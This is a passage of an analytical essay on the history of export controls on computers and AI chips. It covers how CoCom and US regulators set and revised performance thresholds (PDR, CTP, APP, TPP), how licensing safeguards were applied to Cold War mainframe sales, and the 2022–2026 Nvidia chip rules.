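In October 2023 the Biden administration changed the performance thresholds for chips and added several dozen technologies and materials used to make advanced logic chips to the controls. It also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, some of which had seen unusual increases in their chip trade. In December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking tool, some software tools and high-bandwidth memory, and widened the foreign direct product rule. A former Biden official described to Lind and Mastanduno a daily struggle to keep the range of controlled technologies narrow against pressure from the Pentagon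 and other agencies.

In the spring of 2025, the Trump administration added controls on design software and on Nvidia's H20, a chip made to comply with the earlier rules. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. The November 2026 rule expanded the controls again. Besides the limits on remote computing, it affects factories and packaging firms that handle advanced chips for designers who lack US approval. Morrison Foerster explains that these firms now have fewer ways to rebut the presumption that such chips fall under the controls.

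Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who accused Washington of having "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security".

American officials reply that they are closing loopholes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the latest rule as a way to stop customers from evading existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The argument is strong for most of the major additions. A Chinese company barred from importing a chip loses little if it can rent the same chip in Malaysia. Controls on AI chips also make limited sense if China can import the memory it needs to build its own AI chips. These additions serve the original rule's purpose, and its drafters might well have included them in 2022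 if they had foreseen the workarounds.

Other additions are harder to defend on these grounds. A control that the government imposes in spring and trades away by August looks more like a negotiating tool than a security measure. The same doubt applies to parts of the Entity List, the American list of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy US goods. The US government has added Chinese firms to it over sanctions on Iran, the repression of the Uyghurs and a spy balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. Such conduct may deserve penalties, but allies who agreed to restrict military technology did not necessarily agree to penalise it.

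Even a justified addition to a control list gives licensing officers more applications to review and puts more of allied firms' sales at risk. A government that correctly identifies every loophole can therefore still end up with a list it struggles to enforce.

### How CoCom cut its list

Control lists can also shrink. In May 1990 the White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater, announced that the United States would ask CoCom to replace its industrial list with a much shorter "core list", and promised "higher fences around fewer goods". The administration wanted to drop 30 of the industrial list's 120 categories immediately and reduce 13 more.

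Britain had been pressing for something similar. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) records that a Foreign Office representative wanted a new list built from "the bottom up", with no more than 12 categories, because editing the old one was too cumbersome. CoCom approved the British proposal that June, and the minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that members would delete 30 items on 1 July (Hansard, 1990). Tech Monitor put the cut at 38 of 116 categories, which fits the White House's later figure of 33%.

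The members agreed on the core list in May 1991. According to *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), it halved the remaining controls, so about a third of the original list survived both cuts. Western firms could now sell the Soviets personal computers, many minicomputers and ordinary memory chips. Supercomputers and most fibre-optic equipment stayed under control. Tech Monitor reported that the US National Security Agency had argued fibre-optic lines were harder to tap than ordinary telephone wires.

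These cuts came as the Warsaw Pact was collapsing, so they do not show that governments will shorten a list while they still fear the countries it targets. The 1989 decision on personal computers is better evidence for that, because it came before the Berlin Wall fell and was based on proof that the machines were available elsewhere.

Writing a new list from scratch probably helped too, because the unanimity rule then required everyone's agreement to add an item rather than to remove one.

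## Setting the performance limit for computers and chips

A control list that covers "computers" or "AI chips" needs a performance limit above which a product requires a licence. Officials must decide what to measure and where to set the limit, and improving technology undermines both decisions. Since the 1970s they have used four main measures: processing data rate, composite theoretical performance, adjusted peak performance and total processing performance.

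### Processing data rate

CoCom's measure in the 1970s and 1980s was the processing data rate (PDR), which estimates how many bits of instructions and data a processor handles per second. For whole-number arithmetic the formula was:

PDR = (0.85 × bits in an addition instruction + 0.15 × bits in a multiplication instruction + 0.55 × bits in a number) ÷ (0.85 × time for an addition + 0.15 × time for a multiplication)

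Suppose a hypothetical machine has 32-bit instructions and 32-bit numbers, and takes 0.5 microseconds to add and 2 microseconds to multiply. The formula's numerator is 49.6 bits and its denominator is 0.725 microseconds, so the PDR is about 68 million bits per second. A similar formula covered floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for very large and very small numbers, and the higher of the two results was used as the machine's PDR.

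A presidential directive, reproduced in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), raised the American limit for fairly routine sales to communist countries from 8 to 32 million bits per second, ahead of CoCom's 1974 review. Limits later differed by destination. Tech Monitor reported that one round of changes raised China's limit from 285 to 550 million and the Soviet bloc's from 48 to 78 million.

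The measure worked reasonably well for computers with one processor. For computers with several processors, Hong Kong's *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988) took the full rate of the fastest processor and added 75% of the rate of each other processor that shared its memory. Processors with separate memories each counted as a separate computer.

Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, showed that an earlier American rule for China could allow a more powerful computer while blocking a weaker one. Under the rule, a computer could have a PDR of up to 155 million with 72 megabits of memory, or up to 100 million with 134.5 megabits. A machine with sixteen linked processors, each rated at 88 million and with 8 megabits of its own memory, met the second test because the rule applied the speed limit to each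 processor separately. A machine with only two of these processors and 80 megabits of shared memory had a combined rate of 154 million and failed both tests.

### Composite theoretical performance

In June 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). A 2001 version of the computer section of the US control list, *Category 4*, gives the calculation in three steps:

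1. Find the highest rate, R, at which each arithmetic unit can work, in millions of operations per second.
2. Multiply R by an adjustment for the length of the numbers, L = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96). This gives the unit's theoretical performance, TP. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers.
3. Combine the units, starting with the fastest: CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ.

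The coefficient C is 0.75 for every additional unit that shares memory with the others. For units with separate memories it falls in stages from 0.75 to 0.30 as their number grows, and slow connections between them can reduce it further.

The Cray CS6400, a mid-1990s business and scientific server, is a convenient example because it had up to 64 identical processors sharing one memory. Its faster version ran at 85 megahertz, and each processor could complete one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle. R is therefore 85 and L is 1, which gives a TP of 85. Counting only this floating-point work, a machine with all 64 processors has a CTP of 85 × (1 + 63 × 0.75), or about 4,100 Mtops.

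*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a Stanford study funded mainly by the US Commerce Department, reported that a customer could add processors to a CS6400 computer while it was running. With 23 processors, a CS6400 was rated at 1,488 Mtops, just under the American supercomputer limit of 1,500 at the time. Under the 2001 rules, at least, processor boards that would take a computer over the limit also needed a licence. But if the customer found the boards elsewhere and installed them without the manufacturer's help, the manufacturer might never know.

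The supercomputer limit came from the 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan. At first the two governments applied special controls to new machines that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. In 1991 they switched to composite theoretical performance (CTP) and set the limit at 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Goodman and colleagues record that workstation makers were soon classed as supercomputer companies. The Clinton administration wanted to raise the limit to 2,000 Mtops but settled with Japan on 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) put the new limit into American law.

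Ordinary computers needed licences at much lower levels. Tech Monitor reported in the early 1990s that the Commerce Department had decided to raise one threshold from 12.5 to 67 Mtops. American law required the government to make the change alone if CoCom did not agree to it within four months.

### Adjusted peak performance

By the early 2000s, makers of ordinary processors had added circuits for video and sound, which perform many operations on short numbers. CTP counted these operations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) estimates that this overstated some machines' performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. CTP also underrated vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers and which American defence laboratories valued highly.

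Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2005 to replace CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop here is a trillion floating-point operations per second. APP counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of peak 64-bit teraflops × weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, which roughly reflects the share of peak speed each type achieved on real problems. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), which a machine with vector processors reached at a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops and a machine without them at 2.5.

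BIS had considered alternatives to APP, including counting processors and measuring the speed of memory or connections. It rejected them because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. APP remains in use for general-purpose processors, and AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server chips.

### Total processing performance

APP is a poor measure of AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. In October 2022 the United States therefore brought short-number arithmetic back into the calculation. The measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is:

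TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it splits its work into shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations, so the result is the same. Nvidia's data sheet also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping zeros in the data, but the regulation doesn't use those figures.

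Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 on this measure and its interconnect, the connection to other chips, could transfer at least 600 gigabytes per second. The interconnect test was sensible in principle, because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Processors with slow connections had also counted for less under CTP.

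Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and has an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both thresholds for requiring a licence. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which computes just as fast but has an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, a third lower. The A800 fell below the second threshold and needed no licence.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a manufacturer could divide a powerful design into several small chips, each with a low TPP, and the buyer could put them back together. The main group of controlled data-centre chips now includes those with:

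- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

A lower band begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. For chips in this band, exporters need a licence or, in some cases, must notify BIS first.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below this lower band. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,370. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, which gives a density of about 2.9. If Nvidia had achieved the same speed on a chip smaller than about 740 square millimetres, the density would have exceeded 3.2 and the H20 would have been subject to the rule, so the rule in effect gave Nvidia a reason to use a large chip inefficiently.

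The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, but its memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed matters for running a finished model because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, a word or part of a word. If the parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. The H20 can therefore produce text slightly faster for a single user with a short prompt. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once, because it then does more calculation each time it reads the parameters, and it is much better for training. A limit based on TPP alone therefore restricted training far more than running finished models.

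In January 2026 the United States added memory speed to its published criteria. BIS now considers sales to China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which data can move between the chip and its working memory. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS issued the rule, and an independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm the specifications.

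BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the supplier Introl, lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, and the MI325X with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000. The MI325X is so within 1% of the TPP limit, and the H20 had come within about 1.5% of the limit that applied to it.

The table lists the main limits in order. They are not directly comparable across measures, and the groups of countries changed over time.

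| Date | Measure | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1974 | PDR | 8 million bits per second | Fairly routine American sales to communist countries |
| 1974 | PDR | 32 million bits per second | The same, under the new directive |
| 1984 | Floating-point speed | 100 million operations per second | US–Japanese supercomputer controls |
| May 1990 | PDR | 275 million bits per second | American proposal to CoCom for free export |
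| June 1991 | CTP | 195 Mtops | US–Japanese supercomputer controls |
| February 1994 | CTP | 1,500 Mtops | The same |
| January 1996 | CTP | 2,000 Mtops; 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia | US licence requirements |
| October 2000 | CTP | 28,000 Mtops | US licence requirements for countries such as China and Russia |
| December 2003 | CTP | 190,000 Mtops | US licence requirements, except for embargoed countries |
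| April 2006 | APP | 0.75 WT | US rules, following Wassenaar |
| October 2022 | Forerunner of TPP, with interconnect speed | 4,800 and 600 gigabytes per second | US chip controls |
| October 2023 | TPP, with performance density | 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; lower band from 2,400 or 1,600, depending on density | US chip controls |
| January 2026 | TPP, with memory bandwidth | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 gigabytes per second | Case-by-case review of sales to China |

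### Where to put the limit

Few of these numbers came with a public explanation of why that level was chosen. Goodman and colleagues tried to provide a method for choosing one. They began with three conditions that must hold for any limit on computers to make sense: some important military uses must require powerful computers, some hostile or worrying country must be able to pursue those uses, and the computers must be possible to control.

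Under the third condition, the limit should be no lower than the most powerful computer that governments cannot realistically control or the most powerful one that the target countries already have, whichever is faster. With a lower limit, exporters would bear the cost of licensing even though the target countries would have equivalent machines anyway.

Controllability is partly a matter of judgment. Goodman and colleagues considered a computer's size, age and price, how easily a customer could upgrade it, how many had been sold, and whether independent dealers sold it. Companies told them that tracking machines became difficult at between about 200 and several thousand units. They assumed that a popular server became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, by which time a second-hand market would have developed.

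The upper bound depends on how much performance the feared uses require. The researchers asked people who did such work, including weapons designers and military weather forecasters, for the smallest computer on which they could do it usefully, and converted the answers into Mtops. A limit above what an important use requires leaves some computers capable of that use uncontrolled, so the limit should be just below the requirement of the least demanding important use that can still be controlled. If every important use requires less than the lower bound, no limit is worth having.

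For mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military uses began at around 7,000, including the development of acoustic sensors and the processing of certain radar images. Another began at around 10,000, including detailed weather forecasting for military operations. That left room for a limit between 5,000 and 7,000. The study found little reason to go higher at the time, because the next step would release computers capable of several military uses for a modest gain in sales.

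Many of the traditional justifications for controls no longer held. Most of the research and development uses in the study's data needed less than 1,000 Mtops, and countries could do the basic computing for nuclear weapons and codebreaking on machines whose export nobody could control. By this reasoning, the existing limit of 1,500 Mtops was far too low.

The upper bound may be too high. The researchers asked Americans how much computing power they needed, but scientists with worse computers may write more efficient programs and so need less. They acknowledged this but had no good data to correct for it.

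### How the 1990s limits fell behind

The government raised the limits in January 1996, but followed the Stanford study only in part. Johnson (2000) described to the US Senate a system that divided countries into four tiers. In the third tier, which contained 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, possible military buyers needed a licence at a lower performance level than civilian buyers. The civilian limit was 7,000 Mtops. According to GAO (1998), the Stanford study gave 7,000 Mtops as the level below which controls would become increasingly ineffective. That figure is closer to the study's forecast for 1997 than to its estimate for 1995.

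The general limit of 2,000 was still well below the study's lower bound. A limit that low is defensible if its purpose was to make officials review sales rather than to stop them. It cannot have kept that much computing power from a determined buyer.

Goodman and colleagues were fairly accurate in forecasting that the uncontrollable level would pass 16,000 Mtops before the end of the decade. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) let exporters send computers of up to 28,000 Mtops to third-tier countries without an individual licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced a rise to 190,000 Mtops. The main limits rose almost a thousandfold from 1991 to 2003, doubling about every 15 months.

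Mass-market processors caused much of the difficulty in setting a limit. Manufacturers of large computers had once designed their own processors, but by 1995 nearly all of them used chips developed for workstations, because only a large market could repay the cost of development. The machines governments wanted to control therefore contained the same components as machines they could not control. In a piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, James Lewis recalls a 1999 television commercial in which Apple used the export limits to advertise the Mac, showing tanks surrounding the "dangerous" computer.

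Officials did not keep up with the analysis either. Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least every twelve months, but Johnson counted four revisions between 1993 and early 2000. The government also never did the work needed to set the upper bound. GAO found that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not identified how much computing performance the military uses it feared would require. Without those figures, officials could see when a limit had become hard to enforce, but they could not tell what they would lose by raising it.

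A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that controls on computers were still viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It had become difficult to find a use that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue effectively, and that controls could seriously slow.

### Clusters

Buyers could also get around the limits by connecting many permitted machines. The CTP formula did not add together computers linked by an ordinary local network, so a group of networked workstations had no more CTP than its fastest machine. Counting them together would have achieved little, since a buyer could purchase the workstations separately and download free software to coordinate them.

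Clusters did not match supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues report that the connections between a cluster's computers were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside more tightly integrated machines. Clusters worked very well when each computer could take a separate part of the problem, as in image analysis, but poorly for some weather models, whose parts must constantly exchange data. Goodman and colleagues still judged that clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers were at least adequate for about two-thirds of the military research programmes they examined.

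The lower bound was nevertheless based on servers with shared memory, on the reasoning that a limit set by a cluster's total power would release integrated machines useful for many more purposes. This was reasonable in 1995 but became harder to defend as networks improved. By 2006, Chinese clusters built from ordinary components were among the world's 500 fastest computers, and BIS cited them as a reason for setting the new limit at 0.75 WT. By then, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* had included clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers in its definition of a high-performance computer.

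### Applying the method to AI chips

Lewis expects the AI chip limits to fail in the same way the Mtops limits did. Buyers evaded the Mtops limits by combining weaker chips, and officials had to keep raising them because hardware kept improving.

AI chips share several of the features that made 1990s servers hard to control. They are small, companies sell them in very large numbers, and many reach customers through server makers and resellers. Mass-market products have also exceeded the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,280, and Nvidia made a slower version for China after the 2023 rule. But a few smuggled chips are much less useful to an AI developer than one smuggled server was to a weapons designer. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips in one place and the electricity to run them, and an installation that size is harder to hide.

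The lower bound also depends on what the target country can obtain without the regime. If Chinese factories can make chips with a TPP of 10,000 in large quantities, a limit of 4,800 mainly protects them from American competition, but if they can make only a few, the limit still denies China considerable computing power. The 1995 method was based chiefly on the best machine available, but for AI chips the number available matters at least as much.

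Weaker chips can replace stronger ones, but a buyer needs more of them. Matching the computing speed of 10,000 H100s takes about 67,000 H20s. By Nvidia's power ratings, the H100s would draw up to 7 megawatts and the H20s about 27, before counting cooling and networks. The larger cluster also needs more cables and switches, loses more time to communication and has more breakdowns. A well-funded company could accept these drawbacks for one important model, but it would have fewer chips left for experiments and for serving customers.

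The upper bound is difficult to find for AI chips. In 1995 a particular radar system or weather forecast needed a computer with a certain level of performance, and a limit lost its purpose once ordinary machines reached that level. No comparable figure exists for a single AI chip, because developers can spread the work over more chips. Developers also keep increasing the computing they use for their best models, so general progress in chips does not make the controls pointless as it did for fixed military tasks. But a limit meant to block a particular level of AI ability will probably still lose its purpose over time. Goodman and colleagues observed that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing a given task requires.

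In the 1990s the United States raised its limits as ordinary computers became faster, but it has kept its main chip threshold at 4,800 since 2022, even though the H100 scores more than three times that. In January 2026 it changed how officials review some chips above the threshold. A fixed limit becomes stricter each year relative to the best chips on sale elsewhere. It will also cover more ordinary products each year, the same problem that eventually made the Mtops limits hard to defend.

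BIS set the January criteria just above two existing products rather than deriving them from either bound in the 1995 method. It justified them by saying that China's computing capabilities should not exceed American capabilities or supply. A limit on each chip cannot ensure that, since a buyer can make up for slower chips by buying more. The cap on the number of chips sold to China, at half the number sold for use in the United States, addresses the problem more directly. But it applies to each product separately, so a buyer who reaches the cap for one chip can still apply for another.

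## Licensing sales and checking how the goods are used

An item above the performance limit can still be exported to a target country if the exporter's government licenses the sale. Licensing officials must judge how the buyer will use the item, mostly from information the buyer supplies, and may attach conditions to its use. In the 1970s, as Western governments eased relations with Moscow and Beijing, they licensed several large computers on condition that the manufacturer monitor them. The United States has recently licensed AI chips for China with much lighter supervision.

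### From application to delivery

The paperwork for a sensitive export has changed little since CoCom's early years. Not every sale involves every step below. For instance, import certificates and delivery verification mainly apply to trade between friendly countries, where the worry is that the importer will resell the goods.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| End-user statement, signed by the buyer | The buyer has promised a particular use, usually at a particular place | Whether the buyer will keep the promise |
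| Import certificate, issued by the buyer's government | That government knows about the purchase and accepts responsibility for controlling re-export | Whether it will enforce its controls |
| Allied review, under CoCom | No other member objects to the sale as described | Whether the description is complete |
| Conditions on the licence | The exporter or buyer has specific duties | Whether anyone would notice a breach |
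| Delivery verification, issued by the importing country | The goods arrived there | Where they went afterwards |

Buyers sometimes forge these papers, but genuine ones can fail too. GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) examined eight disputed sales. In one, the Commerce Department licensed an American company in 1978 to send the Soviet Union technical data on protective coatings for metal. The Pentagon knew that Soviet officials had discussed using one of the coatings on military jet engines. The company eventually named the shipbuilding ministry as the recipient, but the licences named no one, contrary to Commerce's regulations. The Soviet government could therefore pass the data to anyone.

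In another case, a firm in another CoCom country wanted to sell Poland equipment for making integrated circuits. American officials suspected that the package included American machines but could not confirm it, because the documents listed the type and quantity of equipment without brands or model numbers. President Nixon withdrew the American objection in 1972. When an American team later toured Polish factories, its hosts kept it away from much of the equipment. A senior Polish official explained that Poland had bought some of its machines illegally and might lose its suppliers if the Americans confirmed this.

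Reviewers can also overlook a product's military uses. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed five systems for finding oil containing a new kind of processor that was also useful for detecting submarines. This use had been widely reported since 1968, but GAO found no sign that anyone reviewing the licences had considered it.

### Exceptions during détente

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes the weekly meetings in Paris at which CoCom's members considered requests for exceptions to the embargo. They were supposed to decide within 18 days, with extensions if necessary. The United States missed the deadlines more often than any other member, and some of its officials did not know the deadlines existed.

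Members submitted between 1,057 and 1,798 exception requests a year from 1974 to 1977. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation, and computers accounted for at least half of the value in each of the last five of those years. The committee rarely refused a request, turning down 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977.

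These figures probably make CoCom look more permissive than it was, because governments withdrew some requests and never submitted others that they expected to fail. They also settled some of the hardest cases privately, at a high political level. Still, CoCom regularly granted around a thousand exceptions a year, so its embargo had become closer to a licensing system.

Members also used the review to protect their own companies. In 1978 one member blocked the sale of an American laser to the Soviet truck maker ZIL because the United States had objected to that member's request to sell ZIL the same type of equipment. The Commerce Department then licensed two lasers without the welding attachments. GAO pointed out that the attachments could be exported to the Soviet bloc without a licence, so ZIL may have obtained them anyway.

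In 1972 the Commerce Department licensed an American company to sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision bearings, more than a decade after it had revoked similar licences. GAO does not name the company, but the details match the Bryant Chucking Grinder Company of Vermont. The sale was the most disputed of the period. It apparently did not need a CoCom exception, because the United States had recently tried and failed to have CoCom control such machines.

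The reviewing officials knew that the grinders could and probably would ease Soviet military shortages of precision bearings. Four months before the approval, an interagency committee unanimously recommended refusal. Commerce then sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory that used American and Swiss grinders side by side, and the technician concluded that the machines were comparable. The Pentagon dropped its objection and the committee reversed its recommendation. GAO notes that the Pentagon never addressed whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling. Nixon's stated policy was also that foreign availability did not justify approving exports that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

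Critics blamed the grinders for the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Schlafly wrote in *Exporting U.S. Technology* that the Soviets imported 164 of them and that the tiny bearings the machines helped make were essential to guiding missiles with several warheads. But the Soviet Union first deployed such a missile in 1974, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), so its engineers must have done most of the design work before machines licensed in 1972 could have made much difference. The grinders may have helped with later missiles or with making more of them. If Swiss machines were as good, though, refusing the licence would have prevented that help only if the Swiss had refused too.

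### The Intourist computers

IBM's proposed sale to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency, shows how far conditions on use could go. Intourist wanted a reservation system that could handle 11 million travellers a year. IBM offered two linked computers, a 370/145 and a larger 370/158, with 48 disk drives and 187 terminals. The 370/158 had a processing data rate of 43 million bits per second, above CoCom's normal limit of 32 million.

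An interagency task force studied how to prevent misuse. Robert Ellsworth, an assistant secretary of defense, passed on its findings in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth* (1975), along with "serious doubts" about approving the sale. A reservation system must handle the busiest hour of the day, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. The two computers could also work separately, so one could take bookings while the other did weapons calculations.

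The task force first looked for a technical solution. IBM could disable floating-point arithmetic, which weapons designers need and travel agents do not, for about $50,000. But the Soviets could restore it with a small disk that came with every machine of this type and a slight change to the wiring. Slowing the larger computer down would have required about $3 million of software work. The task force concluded that no practical change to the processors would work, and recommended relying on people and records instead:

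- Intourist would promise in writing to use the equipment only for civilian purposes and not to resell it without American permission.
- IBM's Western staff would have free access at all times. They would stay for at least three years after the larger computer was running, and until Intourist's own work took up at least 75% of the system's time.
- Intourist would send the American embassy a monthly log that divided each computer's time into 13 categories, and IBM would countersign it.
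- If IBM's staff were absent for more than a quarter of a computer's running time, IBM would report whether it had been idle or doing approved work.
- After the one-year warranty, IBM would keep at most four months' worth of spare parts on site. It would also take back any major assemblies it replaced.
- IBM would supply 24 disk drives at first instead of 48, and train no more than six system programmers.

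If the United States suspected a significant diversion and got no satisfactory explanation, it could tell IBM to withdraw its staff and stop supplying all parts, maintenance and software. The limit on spare parts made this threat credible, since large computers of the time needed regular repairs.

The logs recorded how long a computer ran but not what a calculation was for. The task force thought that a substantial diversion of the off-line computer "would stand some chance of being detected". It saw no way to stop the KGB, the Soviet security service, from using the system to follow travellers. The KGB had received daily lists of arriving tourists since 1961, and searching the same records on a computer would look like ordinary Intourist work.

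At least the first stage of the sale went ahead. An IBM document published by the Computer History Museum (2020) lists three large IBM systems then installed in the Soviet Union, including a 370/145 at Intourist and a 370/158 at the Kama River truck plant.

### Whether the safeguards held

The Kama computer came with similar conditions, and IBM objected to some of them. It would not let its employees collect information on computer use for the American government, because the Soviets might charge them with espionage. As a compromise, a representative of the plant being monitored compiled the monthly reports and IBM countersigned them. GAO later tried to check which safeguards the final licence contained, but the Commerce Department could not find the document. Judging by other papers, the limits on technology transfer may have been left out.

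GAO reports no diversion of the Kama computer, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards held, because the monitoring could easily have missed one. The Soviets had invested heavily in the plant and needed the computer to run its foundry, so they had little to gain from breaking the safeguards. This is a better reason to think the safeguards mostly held, and licensing officials relied on the same reasoning from the start.

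But the computer could help the Soviet army even when it was used only as licensed, because the plant's trucks went to Afghanistan. The safeguards covered only the computer's time and the training of its operators. At Intourist, too, the task force worried most about a use that could not be distinguished from the licensed one in any log. The safeguards probably discouraged large diversions of computing time, but they could not prevent harm from the ordinary business of an unwelcome customer.

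The chance that safeguards would miss at least one diversion also rose as sales grew. If each installation has a 5% chance of an undetected diversion, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is about 14% with three installations and about 64% with twenty. The task force made the same point without figures and wanted to minimize the number and size of safeguarded installations.

Governments refused some sales outright. Time reported that President Carter at first favoured selling Moscow a Cyber 76, made by the American company Control Data, but changed his mind after Pentagon scientists became alarmed. The American military had used an earlier model in the series for codebreaking and satellite work. According to Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States let Britain sell slower computers to the East but strictly controlled British sales of faster ones. This bargain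 kept Britain committed to CoCom.

### How China bargained over inspection

China was less willing than the Soviet Union to accept foreign inspectors. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) follows one sale from contract to delivery. In 1974 Control Data's French subsidiary and a French oil-exploration company signed a $6.7 million contract to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for processing seismic data. Because the computer contained American technology, the subsidiary needed approval from the US government as well as CoCom, and it applied through its American parent in May 1975.

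The Chinese importer would not say who would use the computer or for what. The State Department eventually accepted a letter with most of this information in place of a formal end-user statement. In March 1976 the Commerce Department set conditions stricter than Control Data had expected, which the importer was certain to reject. Control Data then proposed a service agreement under which a technician would spend 18 months on site and might visit afterwards. The Chinese agreed but did not give the technician unrestricted access to the machine.

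The US government approved the sale in October 1976 and withdrew its objection in CoCom. The computer arrived in September 1979, about five years after the contract. During the same period, the US government refused to let the American company Burroughs sell China a comparable computer, the B-7700. The B-7700 had many possible uses, so it required strict inspection, which China would not accept. Officials thought that a computer limited to offshore seismic work needed less inspection.

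Gong quotes the historian Mario Daniels, who called the controls on computer sales to the Soviet Union a "special, unusually elaborate international regime". The Cyber 172 went to China under much lighter controls. A buyer with other possible suppliers could bargain over inspection as well as price. The French government was also pressing Washington to let a French company make the sale.

CoCom later stopped reviewing sales of simpler computers in advance. Under an accord that took effect in January 1985, governments could license these sales themselves and send the committee monthly reports, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*. This saved time, but the allies learned about a sale too late to object.

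### Foreign-owned chip plants in China

The October 2022 rule created a problem for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all own factories in China that depend on American tools and parts. The United States first gave them temporary waivers, then made their main Chinese plants "validated end users", a status that lets suppliers ship approved items without a separate licence for each delivery. In return, the plants' owners must accept on-site reviews by American officials.

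In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this status for Samsung and SK Hynix on 31 December, and TSMC's plant in Nanjing lost it on the same date. BIS said it intended to let the companies keep running their existing factories but not expand or upgrade them. The companies then received annual licences for 2026.

These waivers are easier to justify than the mainframe sales were. Samsung controls its factory in Xi'an and has its own reasons to keep Chinese competitors from learning its methods, whereas IBM's engineers were only visitors at Intourist. Refusing parts would also have punished allied companies for investments they made before the controls existed. Annual licences work somewhat like IBM's four-month limit on spare parts, because a chip factory constantly needs replacement parts and the supplier can stop sending them. However, the companies cannot plan far ahead, and their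 governments have to ask Washington for the licences again every year.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the American government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. In July the government promised to grant licences, and it began issuing them in August, after Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden ways to track it or shut it down, which Nvidia denied. The regulators also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

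The H200, a far more powerful chip, followed a similar course. In December 2025 and January 2026 the United States moved to allow sales to China in return for 25% of the proceeds, and Beijing again had to decide whether to let the chips in. In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small quantities, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

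Supporters of these sales argue that the revenue funds research and that refusing to sell would give Huawei a protected market. They also expect Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips to keep using its software.

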